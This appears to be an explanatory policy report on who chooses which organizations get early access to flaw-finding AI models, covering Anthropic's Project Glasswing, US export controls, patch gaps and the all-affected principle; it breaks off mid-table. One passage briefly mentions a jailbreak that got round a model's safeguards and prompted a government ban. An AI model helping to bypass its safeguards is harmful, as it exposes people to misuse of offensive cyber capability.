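# Who may choose the world's early cyber defenders: the claims of people outside the deciding country

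## How early access to flaw-finding AI has been given out

Some AI models can find security flaws in software. Early access lets selected organizations use such a model before others may use it at the same strength, so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get a comparable one. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, withheld its newest model from the public but gave about 50 partners access. Since then, the allocator, meaning the company or government that decides who gets access, has been Anthropic, its US rival OpenAI or the US government. The software these models check runs in almost every country, so the allocator's choices affect many people who do not belong to the political community that authorized the allocator, if any did. This report calls them outsiders.

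### Flaws, fixes and why one model serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using that flaw. A patch is a change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the makers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it and no patch exists. Zero-days can go unnoticed for many years. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* credits Anthropic's model with finding several flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD.

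A published patch protects a machine only once the owner installs it. The time between publication and installation on a given machine is called the patch gap. This period is risky for the owner because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was.

A careful defender finds a flaw, writes an exploit to confirm it, writes a patch, and reruns the exploit to check that the patch works. An attacker needs only the first two steps. A model that can do the defender's whole job can therefore do the attacker's too, and a developer cannot easily train one skill without the other. Anthropic attributed its model's strength in security to a general ability to understand and modify complex software in *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of the April program.

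A developer can put filters around a model and vet the people who use it without them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Claude Mythos. Because the underlying model is the same, much of the protection against misuse depends on which organizations are approved.

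### Good choices and rightful choosers

Such a list raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the choice was good, meaning that it got the model to the right defenders early enough without also helping criminals. The other is who had the right to make that choice. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept, or at least not to obstruct. A mandate is narrower, because it is decision-making authority that a particular group has granted through an accepted procedure, such as an election or a statute. The US government has a mandate from American voters but not from Brazilians, even if its policy toward Brazil is wise.

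Whether a chooser is legitimate is a separate question from whether it chooses well, since a company that nobody elected may pick excellent defenders and an elected government acting within its legal powers may pick badly. Legitimacy may not always require a mandate, either. Few people would think it right to obstruct a passer-by who starts organizing buckets at a fire just because nobody elected them.

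### Anthropic picks the first two hundred

As far as its April announcement shows, Anthropic alone chose who first received access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. It named eleven launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not list them. According to NDTV, the first 50 or so partners were mostly US companies. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, which look after the free, shared code inside most commercial products.

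On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The new group extended the program to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and included many vendors whose code other organizations depend on. Anthropic said it chose these organizations because a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start.

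Anthropic said the expansion came from several weeks of work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It also mentioned conversations with "governments" in general, but the US government was the only one it named as a collaborator.

Anthropic did not publish the list of countries. The Bridge Chronicle, relaying the Financial Times, reported fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. NDTV's list, which comes from a single unnamed source, has seven countries, all among those fourteen. The longer list may be complete if Anthropic's figure includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which would bring the total to sixteen. Otherwise, at least two countries are missing from it.

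The reported list includes no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia, and India is the only country on it that is not rich. Some recipients serve the whole world. The Bridge Chronicle mentions SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and reports that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. People in unlisted countries may therefore have benefited, but no organization of their own is reported to have been able to use the model on the software it writes and runs. In June, about two hundred organizations, researchers and maintainers had tools of this strength or were in line for them. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands would probably need them, and that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further.

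### The US government takes a hand

On the day of that expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft had called on developers to give the federal government access up to 90 days before release, a period the signed version cut sharply. Accounts differ on how far the order binds developers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the framework as voluntary but say it signals that models with advanced cyber capabilities may need closer coordination between companies and the state. Lennett (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

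*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model counts, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

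So a developer may, on paper, decline all of it. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before release to the public, so the US government gets access first, the chosen partners second and everyone else last.

The order refers to an "America First cybersecurity effort" and directs officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not mention foreign defenders, even allied ones. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States.

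However, Section 3(c) limits only Section 3, and the order does not change the powers agencies hold under other laws. The government used one of those powers ten days later, on 12 June, when Anthropic received an export control directive, a legal order restricting who may receive a technology. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the filtered version of its new model, to the public earlier that week, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the directive unprecedented and reports a US official's confirmation that it came from the Commerce Department.

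The directive left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for all customers. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), Anthropic did this because it had no reliable way to check every user.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) addressed together whether the decision was good and whether the government had the right to make it as it did. On the first question, the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. On the second, it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent,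 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it held that this one was not.

That is a serious complaint. By the same standard, Anthropic's own conduct in April is open to criticism, because it chose 50 organizations under no statute and published fewer than a quarter of their names. Anthropic could answer that withholding its own product is different from ordering others to withhold theirs. That answer is fair with respect to its customers, but it is less clear what it offers people who were never customers and whose safety depended on the selection.

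According to Anthropic, no customer kept access to Mythos 5 during the ban, though there may have been exceptions inside the US government. When *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the end of the ban, its publisher, Nextgov/FCW, was still linking to a June headline that "parts of" the NSA had lost Mythos 5 amid a supply chain dispute with Anthropic. Other parts may have kept it, but the headline doesn't prove that, and the dispute may have had little to do with the directive. Anthropic stated that access to all its other models would continue, which should include the older Mythos Preview, the version that the partners of April and June had signed up for. If so, the foreign partners fell back by one model rather than losing all access.

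Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government restored access only for Americans, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected "trusted" US organizations. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites a source who put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500. The policy was driven by worry about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, but the release also left out organizations far from that description, such as Swedish power companies and Indian banks. At the start of the month, Anthropic had selected organizations based on how much damage an attack could do. By the end of June, they also had to be American and trusted by the government.

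On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under its version of trusted access, only a small group of vetted partners could use the model in the meantime, and OpenAI had shared their details with the authorities. This looks much like the arrangement in the executive order, in which the developer and the government both see the list of partners, although that framework was not due until August.

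The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic was still working with the US government on wider access within Glasswing. The government was therefore still discussing who would get the model after its legal ban had ended.

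### From a partner list to an application form

Over the following months Anthropic moved from picking partners to vetting applicants. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and started a $35 million fund for open-source software, as described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Security teams now apply for one of three tiers. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes Mythos and "new models moving forward".

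A hospital network that nobody at Anthropic had thought of can now apply for access instead of having to wait for an invitation. But the company still writes the criteria and reads the applications. The price has also fallen. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, costs $8 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview in April.

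Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) puts the number of vulnerabilities found at more than 100,000. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says that a subset of the organizations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. These figures count confirmed flaws, not flaws that have been fixed or fixes that have reached every machine. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and announced on-site engineers for the defenders of infrastructure and free regular scans for open-source projects. The number of flaws found is therefore an incomplete measure of how well access was allocated, because access is worth most to organizations that also have the staff to act on what they find.

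The latest access terms come from two announcements on 30 November. Verified security teams in the US public sector can now use Mythos 5.2 in a government section of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate and that meets US arms export rules. Verified organizations elsewhere get access through the ordinary program, and the general public has Fable 5.2 with its filters on.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay proposing legislation on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) highlighted the company's delay in training its next model. More important for early access, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused general release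 of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause may well be prudent, but it could also lengthen the head start that verified teams have. If Anthropic keeps to its October terms, those teams will get each new model while everyone else stays with Fable 5.2 for as long as the company thinks necessary.

A private company and a national government have decided who gets early access, and for much of the summer they made the choice between them. Americans elected that government, but a patient at a clinic in Nairobi or a depositor at a bank in Lima had no vote in it and has no seat on Anthropic's board. No organization from either person's region is known to have been on the June list. Most of the people these choices affect are in roughly the same position. Some of the choices may have been good, even for the patient and the depositor, but it is still an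 open question whether anything gave the company or the government the right to make them, and if nothing did, what would.

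## Working out who is affected

The patient in Nairobi and the depositor in Lima have a stake in a list of early defenders only if the list affects the computers their clinic and bank depend on. It can do so in at least five ways. Some protect people who aren't on the list, others put those people at greater risk, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. An allocator has to work out who is affected, and how, before asking whether being affected gives anyone a right to a say.

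### Fixes to shared software

When the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the fix benefits, even people who have never heard of the company whose model found the flaw. This is the best-documented effect, and the clearest recent case is PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs on more than 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

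Early access contributed to this. As Krazit reported in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), researchers at the security firm Calif found the flaws through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that lets open-source projects use cybersecurity models closed to the public. Calif reported the flaws on 11 August, and ten weeks later the fix came out everywhere on the same day, so a web shop in Lima could download it as soon as a bank in New York could.

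The models deserve only part of the credit. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit found one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's engineers disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other people's code, nobody knew how to use it to run code, and the work kept stalling. The August reports showed how bad the flaw was and made it the top priority. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found them too.

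The benefit reaches only machines whose owners can and do install the fix. PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. Researchers at the network company Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. These are rough worldwide figures, and they don't show which countries the unpatched machines are in.

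Even people who install patches promptly can be less safe than they think. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) points out that installing a patched package does not prove that the server has stopped running the old, flawed process. A month after the October release, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical fixes, which were needed partly because one of the October repairs was incomplete.

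In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that banks everywhere rely on the same cloud platforms, operating systems and open-source code, so one flaw can hit many institutions in several countries at nearly the same time. If that is right, repairing the flaw early protects all of them. But the note analyses how the financial system is built and does not measure how much harm has crossed borders. The two disruptions it cites as precedents, in the payment systems of the euro area and the Bank of England, were technical failures, not attacks.

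### The patch gap

During the patch gap, attackers can compare the old and patched versions of a program, work out which flaw the patch fixes, and write an exploit for machines that haven't been patched. Releasing a patch can therefore protect people who install it within days but expose people who take months.

The PHP case shows how seriously defenders take this, since the people who knew about the flaws tried to keep them secret until everyone could get the patch. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported that news of the flaws leaked one day before the planned release. According to Greig, the developers released the patch a day early, after rumors had begun to spread on social media and Calif had mistakenly published a video of its exploit working.

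Then Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, shipped the fix to its users a few hours before everyone else had it. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaw was disclosed. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that reports of attacks already under way justified shipping early. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not hold up.

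Whoever is right about the reports, a private company made a decision to benefit its customers, and that decision changed the risk for millions of people who were not its customers. Early access to a model raises the same problem on a larger scale.

It is less clear that attackers did much with the head start. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before the release, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026). But the PHP Foundation checked the exploit code circulating the evening before the release and found none that worked. Syed and Khan conclude that the evidence supports the claim that attacks were attempted, but not that the attackers used AI. People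 did lose services that nobody had attacked, because companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is older but better evidence of actual harm to slow patchers. WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), hit more than 200,000 systems in about 150 countries, two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited. The attackers used an exploit that the NSA had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April; they had not learned about the flaw from the fix. The case therefore strongly supports the claim that slow patching leaves people in many countries open to attack, though it is weak evidence that attackers learn about flaws from fixes.

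Adrian and colleagues also chart the average time between the public disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack. That time has fallen sharply since 2018, while the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has risen steeply. For an allocator, faster exploitation makes a long patch gap more dangerous, but if attackers often have the flaw before the fix comes out, holding the fix back protects fewer people. The chart covers only exploited flaws. If it groups them by year of disclosure, it also exaggerates the recent speed, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have taken three years to exploit.

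It is reasonable to infer that poorer countries patch more slowly on average, though the evidence is indirect. Adrian and colleagues expect institutions in emerging and developing economies to lag because they have fewer staff and weaker security routines, but they give no patching times. The World Bank's *Beyond just IT*, a staff post about a 2024 report, puts cybersecurity spending at $1 per person in India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. Spending is an imperfect measure of protection, since security engineers earn less in India and people there may have fewer devices to protect, but those differences are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

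### Software that nobody with access maintains

Some software never gets fixed because nobody has scanned it with a strong AI model. Examples might include an accounts system that a small firm writes for forty rural lenders, or a land registry that a ministry maintains itself. Programs like these stay unscanned if early access goes mainly to the makers of software with hundreds of millions of users, as it did in June.

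FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written for people who provide financial services to the poor, says it is unclear whether protection will extend to microfinance lenders, mobile-money companies and community banks. It describes a ransomware attack in July 2024 on a technology provider that served small banks across rural India. The attack disrupted payments at nearly 300 institutions, and customers could not withdraw cash or pay digitally, although nobody reported financial losses. It shows that many people can depend on a supplier that would be unlikely to appear on a list of globally important companies, but it happened before Project Glasswing existed and so is not evidence of the effects of being left out of the project.

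Adrian and colleagues seem inconsistent about how much danger custom-built banking applications are in. They write that banks in emerging economies rely more on small vendors for these applications, which get patches more slowly. They then count AI's lower effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor. Earlier in the same note, though, they say that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in old or specialized code that few human attackers could read. If the earlier passage is right, these systems are losing the protection that their obscurity gave them.

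Since October a small vendor has been able to apply for access to Mythos, so its software doesn't have to stay unscanned. The vendor still needs to know that the program exists, pass the vetting, and have someone who can write the fixes. Who got access first is well documented, but no published case confirms the inference that attackers have since found flaws in the remaining software.

### Attackers choosing other targets

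If early access makes well-known software harder to attack, criminals may turn to easier targets, and people outside the program would then be worse off than if it had never existed. This is the most troubling of the possible effects, because protecting some people would harm outsiders, but the evidence for it is limited.

The World Bank's *From fiction to reality*, which is about the same 2024 report, comes closest to measuring whether attackers move from strong targets to weak ones. Between 2014 and 2023, cyber incidents grew 3.1-fold in countries with weak national cybersecurity and twofold in those with stronger protection. Attackers switching countries would produce that pattern, but nobody tracked them doing so, and other explanations also fit. Countries with weak protection may have come online faster, giving attackers more to attack, and may have started from fewer incidents. The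 report counts disclosed incidents, so better reporting could also account for part of the rise.

Whether attackers switch victims also depends on their motive. A criminal after money can switch easily, but someone who wants to embarrass a particular government cannot. *From fiction to reality* says that 59% of incidents in developing countries are politically driven, but *Beyond just IT*, summarizing the same report, says that the main motive in emerging markets is financial gain. If the first is right, most attackers in developing countries chose their targets for political reasons, and better defenses in California will not divert many more attackers to those countries.

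Attackers may also prefer well-connected targets to weak ones. Companies in Japan must report breaches of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) gives counts of fewer than 200 a month until June, 212 in July, 235 in August, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October. The total since April reached 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

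Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes that the headline figure of 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, counts many of them more than once. But the data leave out financial and telecommunications firms. *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI. The PHP flaws probably had little to do with the surge, because the count stops on 16 October, a day before the earliest attempt that Amazon recorded.

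In November, many breaches came through shared suppliers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports a survey by MM Research Institute, a private firm, that found 237 breaches that month, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses. Until the summer, such providers had fewer than ten breaches a month. One attack, on a service run by the company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. The institute's total for the full month is far below the commission's total for half a month, so the two evidently count differently and their figures aren't comparable.

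Japan was also on the reported list of countries whose organizations gained early access in June. The surge is a good reason not to treat a whole country as protected just because some of its organizations have the model. It does not prove that access failed, because nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without early access.

### Dependence on a foreign supplier

An organization that builds its defenses around someone else's model can lose access to that model. This happened in June, when the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and organizations abroad could do nothing about it. Adrian and colleagues warn more generally that a few global firms supply both frontier AI and the cloud services that banks depend on, so trouble at one can spread to all its customers.

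A second supplier helps with only some of these failures. OpenAI announced competing cybersecurity models soon after Mythos Preview, so a bank in Milan could keep one as a backup in case Anthropic had an outage or raised its prices. But both companies are American, so the US government could end the bank's access to both with a single order.

In the longer term, countries may stop training their own experts or developing their own tools because the foreign service is so good, though this is speculation so far. Refusing the service would leave in place flaws that the model would have found. A country deciding whether to accept early access therefore has to weigh some protection now against the chance of losing it at a bad moment, which depends partly on its relations with the United States. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*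 reports that Anthropic's chief executive spoke of working with officials to defend the US and its allies, so countries that are not US allies have more reason to worry about losing access.

### An invented example with two countries

One decision can help two countries very unequally. Suppose countries A and B have a million machines each. In A, 800,000 of them run software whose makers have early access, and in B 500,000 do. Owners in A install fixes after 10 days and owners in B after 60. One machine open to attack for one day counts as one machine-day of exposure.

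With early access, the makers find the flaw first, and attacks start 5 days after they publish the fix. Each covered machine in A is exposed for 10 − 5 = 5 days, for a total of 4 million machine-days. Each one in B is exposed for 60 − 5 = 55 days, for a total of 27.5 million. Without early access, attackers find the flaw first and start attacking 20 days before the fix comes out. A's covered machines are each exposed for 10 + 20 = 30 days, or 24 million machine-days in total, and B's for 60 + 20 = 80 days, or 40 million.

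Early access therefore cuts exposure on these machines by 83% in A and 31% in B. It does nothing for the other 200,000 machines in A or the other 500,000 in B.

The percentages can mislead, though. Early access saves every covered machine the same 25 days, in either country. B's percentage is lower because its owners take so long to install the fix that 25 days is a small part of their exposure. Its total saving is lower, 12.5 million machine-days against A's 20 million, because fewer of its machines run covered software. Faster patching would solve only the first of these problems:

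| Country and time to install | With early access (million machine-days) | Without it (million machine-days) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 days | 4 | 24 | 83% |
| B, 60 days | 27.5 | 40 | 31% |
| B, 30 days | 12.5 | 25 | 50% |
| B, 10 days | 2.5 | 15 | 83% |

If B cuts its installation time from 60 days to 30, its exposure with early access falls by another 15 million machine-days, which is more than early access itself saved. B would have less exposure patching in 30 days without early access (25 million machine-days) than in 60 days with it (27.5 million). Neither faster patching nor early access helps the 500,000 machines on unscanned software.

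So far both countries come out ahead, but this assumes that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance of this, and that otherwise the flaw stays unknown and harms nobody. Expected exposure without early access then halves, to 12 million machine-days in A and 20 million in B. With early access it is still 4 million in A and 27.5 million in B, because publishing the fix reveals the flaw in any case. Early access therefore leaves A much better off and B worse off.

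B gains only if the chance that attackers would have found the flaw is above about 69% (27.5/40). For A, the threshold is about 17% (4/24). If B patched in 30 days, its threshold would fall to 50%.

Nobody knows the real chance that someone else will find a given flaw, and it must vary from flaw to flaw. A bug that sat unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years suggests that the chance used to be low for some flaws. The PHP flaws, which several teams found with AI within months, suggest that it is now much higher, and it should keep rising as more people get comparable models. This is a good reason to fix flaws early, but it doesn't guarantee that every fix helps every country.

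Attackers could also wipe out the gain by switching to unscanned machines. B would lose its saving of 12.5 million machine-days if each of its 500,000 unscanned machines were exposed for 25 extra days. A, which gains more, would lose its saving only if each of its 200,000 unscanned machines were exposed for 100 extra days.

The example is crude because it treats a hospital server and a home laptop alike and assumes that every owner in a country patches on the same day. But an allocator that tried to fill in even these few numbers for real countries would get a better idea of which ones it doesn't know.

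### Listing the affected groups

Someone choosing early defenders, or judging such a choice, can work outward from the list of recipients:

1. For each proposed recipient, write down the software it makes or maintains. A bank that writes code only for itself protects its own customers, while a maintainer of PHP protects most of the web.
2. Find out who runs that software and in which countries, including people on old versions that will never get a fix. Where nobody knows, put "unknown" and not zero.
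3. Divide those users by how quickly they install fixes. National cybersecurity agencies and industry associations may have figures; otherwise use a range.
4. Ask people in the countries concerned which important services run on software that no recipient maintains. A company in San Francisco is unlikely to know what a Kenyan clinic uses for its patient records.
5. Follow each system to the people who rely on it without running it, such as patients, depositors and pensioners.
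6. For each group, compare what would probably happen with the proposed list, with a different list, and with no early access at all. Record losses as well as gains, and mark whether each rests on a documented case or on an inference.
7. Add the groups that would suffer if the supplier or its government withdrew access.

The most common mistake is to count only customers. They are easy to find because they have contracts and account managers, but the people in the fifth step far outnumber them. The 2,200 companies hit through Plaid's service knew they were using it, but many of the people whose data those companies held had probably never heard of it.

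Counting only benefits is harder to spot, because the figures can be accurate. Anthropic's count of the serious flaws its first partners found reflects real progress, but each published fix also starts a patch gap on every machine that doesn't have it yet. An allocator that counts the flaws found without estimating those gaps will conclude that B gained from a decision that may have left it worse off.

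## Deciding whether being affected gives a right to a say

If Anthropic had worked through these seven steps before it admitted 150 more organizations in June, and had found that the choice would affect several hundred million people outside the United States, that finding alone would not have shown that any of them should have had a say. A new bakery affects the bakery across the street, but hardly anyone thinks the older bakery should get a vote on whether the new one opens. Political theorists have argued since the 1970s about when being affected does give people a right to a say, and their arguments apply to the patient in Nairobi and the depositor in Lima.

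### The boundary problem

In democratic theory, the demos is the group of people entitled to take part in a decision, and the boundary problem is the question of who belongs to that group. Voting cannot settle this question, because before people can hold a referendum on who may vote, someone has to decide who may vote in that referendum, and so on without end.

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon in Nevada, where the fallout would hit Americans, or near the southern border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. The voters choose the border. Few people would accept the result as democratic, even though every American has an equal vote, because the wrong group voted. Arrhenius also gives the real case of Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, built just across the water from Copenhagen.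 The Danes had hardly any influence over where it stood or when it closed, although a serious accident would arguably have hurt them most.

Frederick Whelan concluded in a pioneering 1983 article that democratic theory cannot solve this problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl was nearly as pessimistic. If they are right, nobody can object on democratic grounds that Anthropic or the US government asked the wrong people about early access, because democratic theory has no standard for deciding who the right people are.

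The best-known rule for who should have a say in a decision is the all-affected interests principle, which includes everyone whose interests the decision affects. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. Dahl endorsed a version of the principle, though he noticed that it might extend voting rights beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because those elections affected his country so much.

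Dahl was writing about governments, but most contributors to the volume Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to companies, charities and other private bodies, so it can cover Anthropic as well as the US government. Fung and Gray open with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, but none of them had any say. A rival view would give a say only to people bound by a decision-maker's rules or force, though *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) suggests treating being bound in this way as a special case of being affected.

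### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

The philosopher Robert Goodin followed the principle to its limit. The argument in Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) runs roughly as follows:

1. A group has to exist before it can vote, so no demos can vote itself into being. Something other than a vote has to pick out its members.
2. Not just any group will do. Otherwise Rhodesia, where a white minority held power, could have counted as a democracy.
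3. Electorates usually follow nations and territories because people who live together affect one another. Their interlinked interests are what justify a shared vote, and borders are only a rough stand-in for those interests.
4. The demos cannot consist of the people whom a decision actually affects. Who they are depends on which option wins, and nobody knows that until the demos has voted.
5. It must therefore include everyone whom any of the options might affect.
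6. Someone also has to choose the options, and that choice affects people too. The demos must therefore include everyone whom any option on any possible agenda might affect.
7. That is nearly everyone. Fully applied, the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

Goodin has since defended the second and third steps at more length. On the second, *Democratically Binding* (2011) argues that a theorist who takes existing groups as given would have to say that the campaigns to give women and workers the vote had nothing to do with democracy. On the third, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) explains that sharing a vote with neighbors made sense because people used to deal with their neighbors more often, on more matters, more deeply and more certainly than with anyone else. Many people now deal with distant strangers in the same way,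 as a bank in Lima does when it runs on American cloud services.

The fourth step is the weak one. The philosopher David Miller has raised the same worry about circularity, and Arrhenius answers it with two policies. Policy 1 gives group X 10 units and takes 10 from group Y. Policy 2 gives X 5 and leaves Y where it was. Y has 10 units at stake in the choice whichever policy wins, even though it seems to be affected only if Policy 1 wins. Y therefore belongs in the demos, and we can know this before the vote. On this view, being affected means that the available options differ in value for you. Arrhenius would then scale a person's influence by the probability that their interests are at stake, which leaves most people with little or no influence over most decisions.

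This seems to answer the fourth step well and removes the reason for the fifth, but it does less about the sixth. Anthropic chose the June group for how catastrophic an attack on their code could be, so a small company that writes software for forty rural lenders probably never came up. If it didn't, the lenders' customers had little at stake in the choice among the candidates Anthropic discussed, and Arrhenius's version would give them almost no say. They lost out earlier, when Anthropic decided what kind of organization to look for. An allocator can address this without polling the whole world by treating its eligibility rules as a separate decision with its own set of affected people.

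Lagerspetz, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and counts this against the principle. Theorists wanted the principle to draw boundaries between electorates, and it can't do that if it includes everyone in every electorate.

Goodin does not expect a world electorate either. *Democratically Binding* concedes that one may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little sympathy for strangers. The 2007 article offers two fallbacks. One is to limit the deciding group's power instead of enlarging the group, so that people decide only matters in which they have a direct interest. The other is to let the group decide but have it compensate the outsiders it affects, under a globally agreed body of law.

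Limiting deciders to choices that affect only themselves works badly for early access. Whichever 150 organizations they choose, each fix those organizations publish opens a patch gap on machines all over the world. Applied strictly, the limit would forbid the whole program and leave the flaws in software that outsiders use. Compensating outsiders fits better because it lets the repairs go ahead.

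### Whom each version would have included in June

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list questions that any full version of the principle has to answer. One is whether it covers people whom a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. Another is whether every interest counts or only especially important ones. The answers make a great difference to who would have had a say in admitting the 150:

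| Who has a say | In the June decision |
|---|---|
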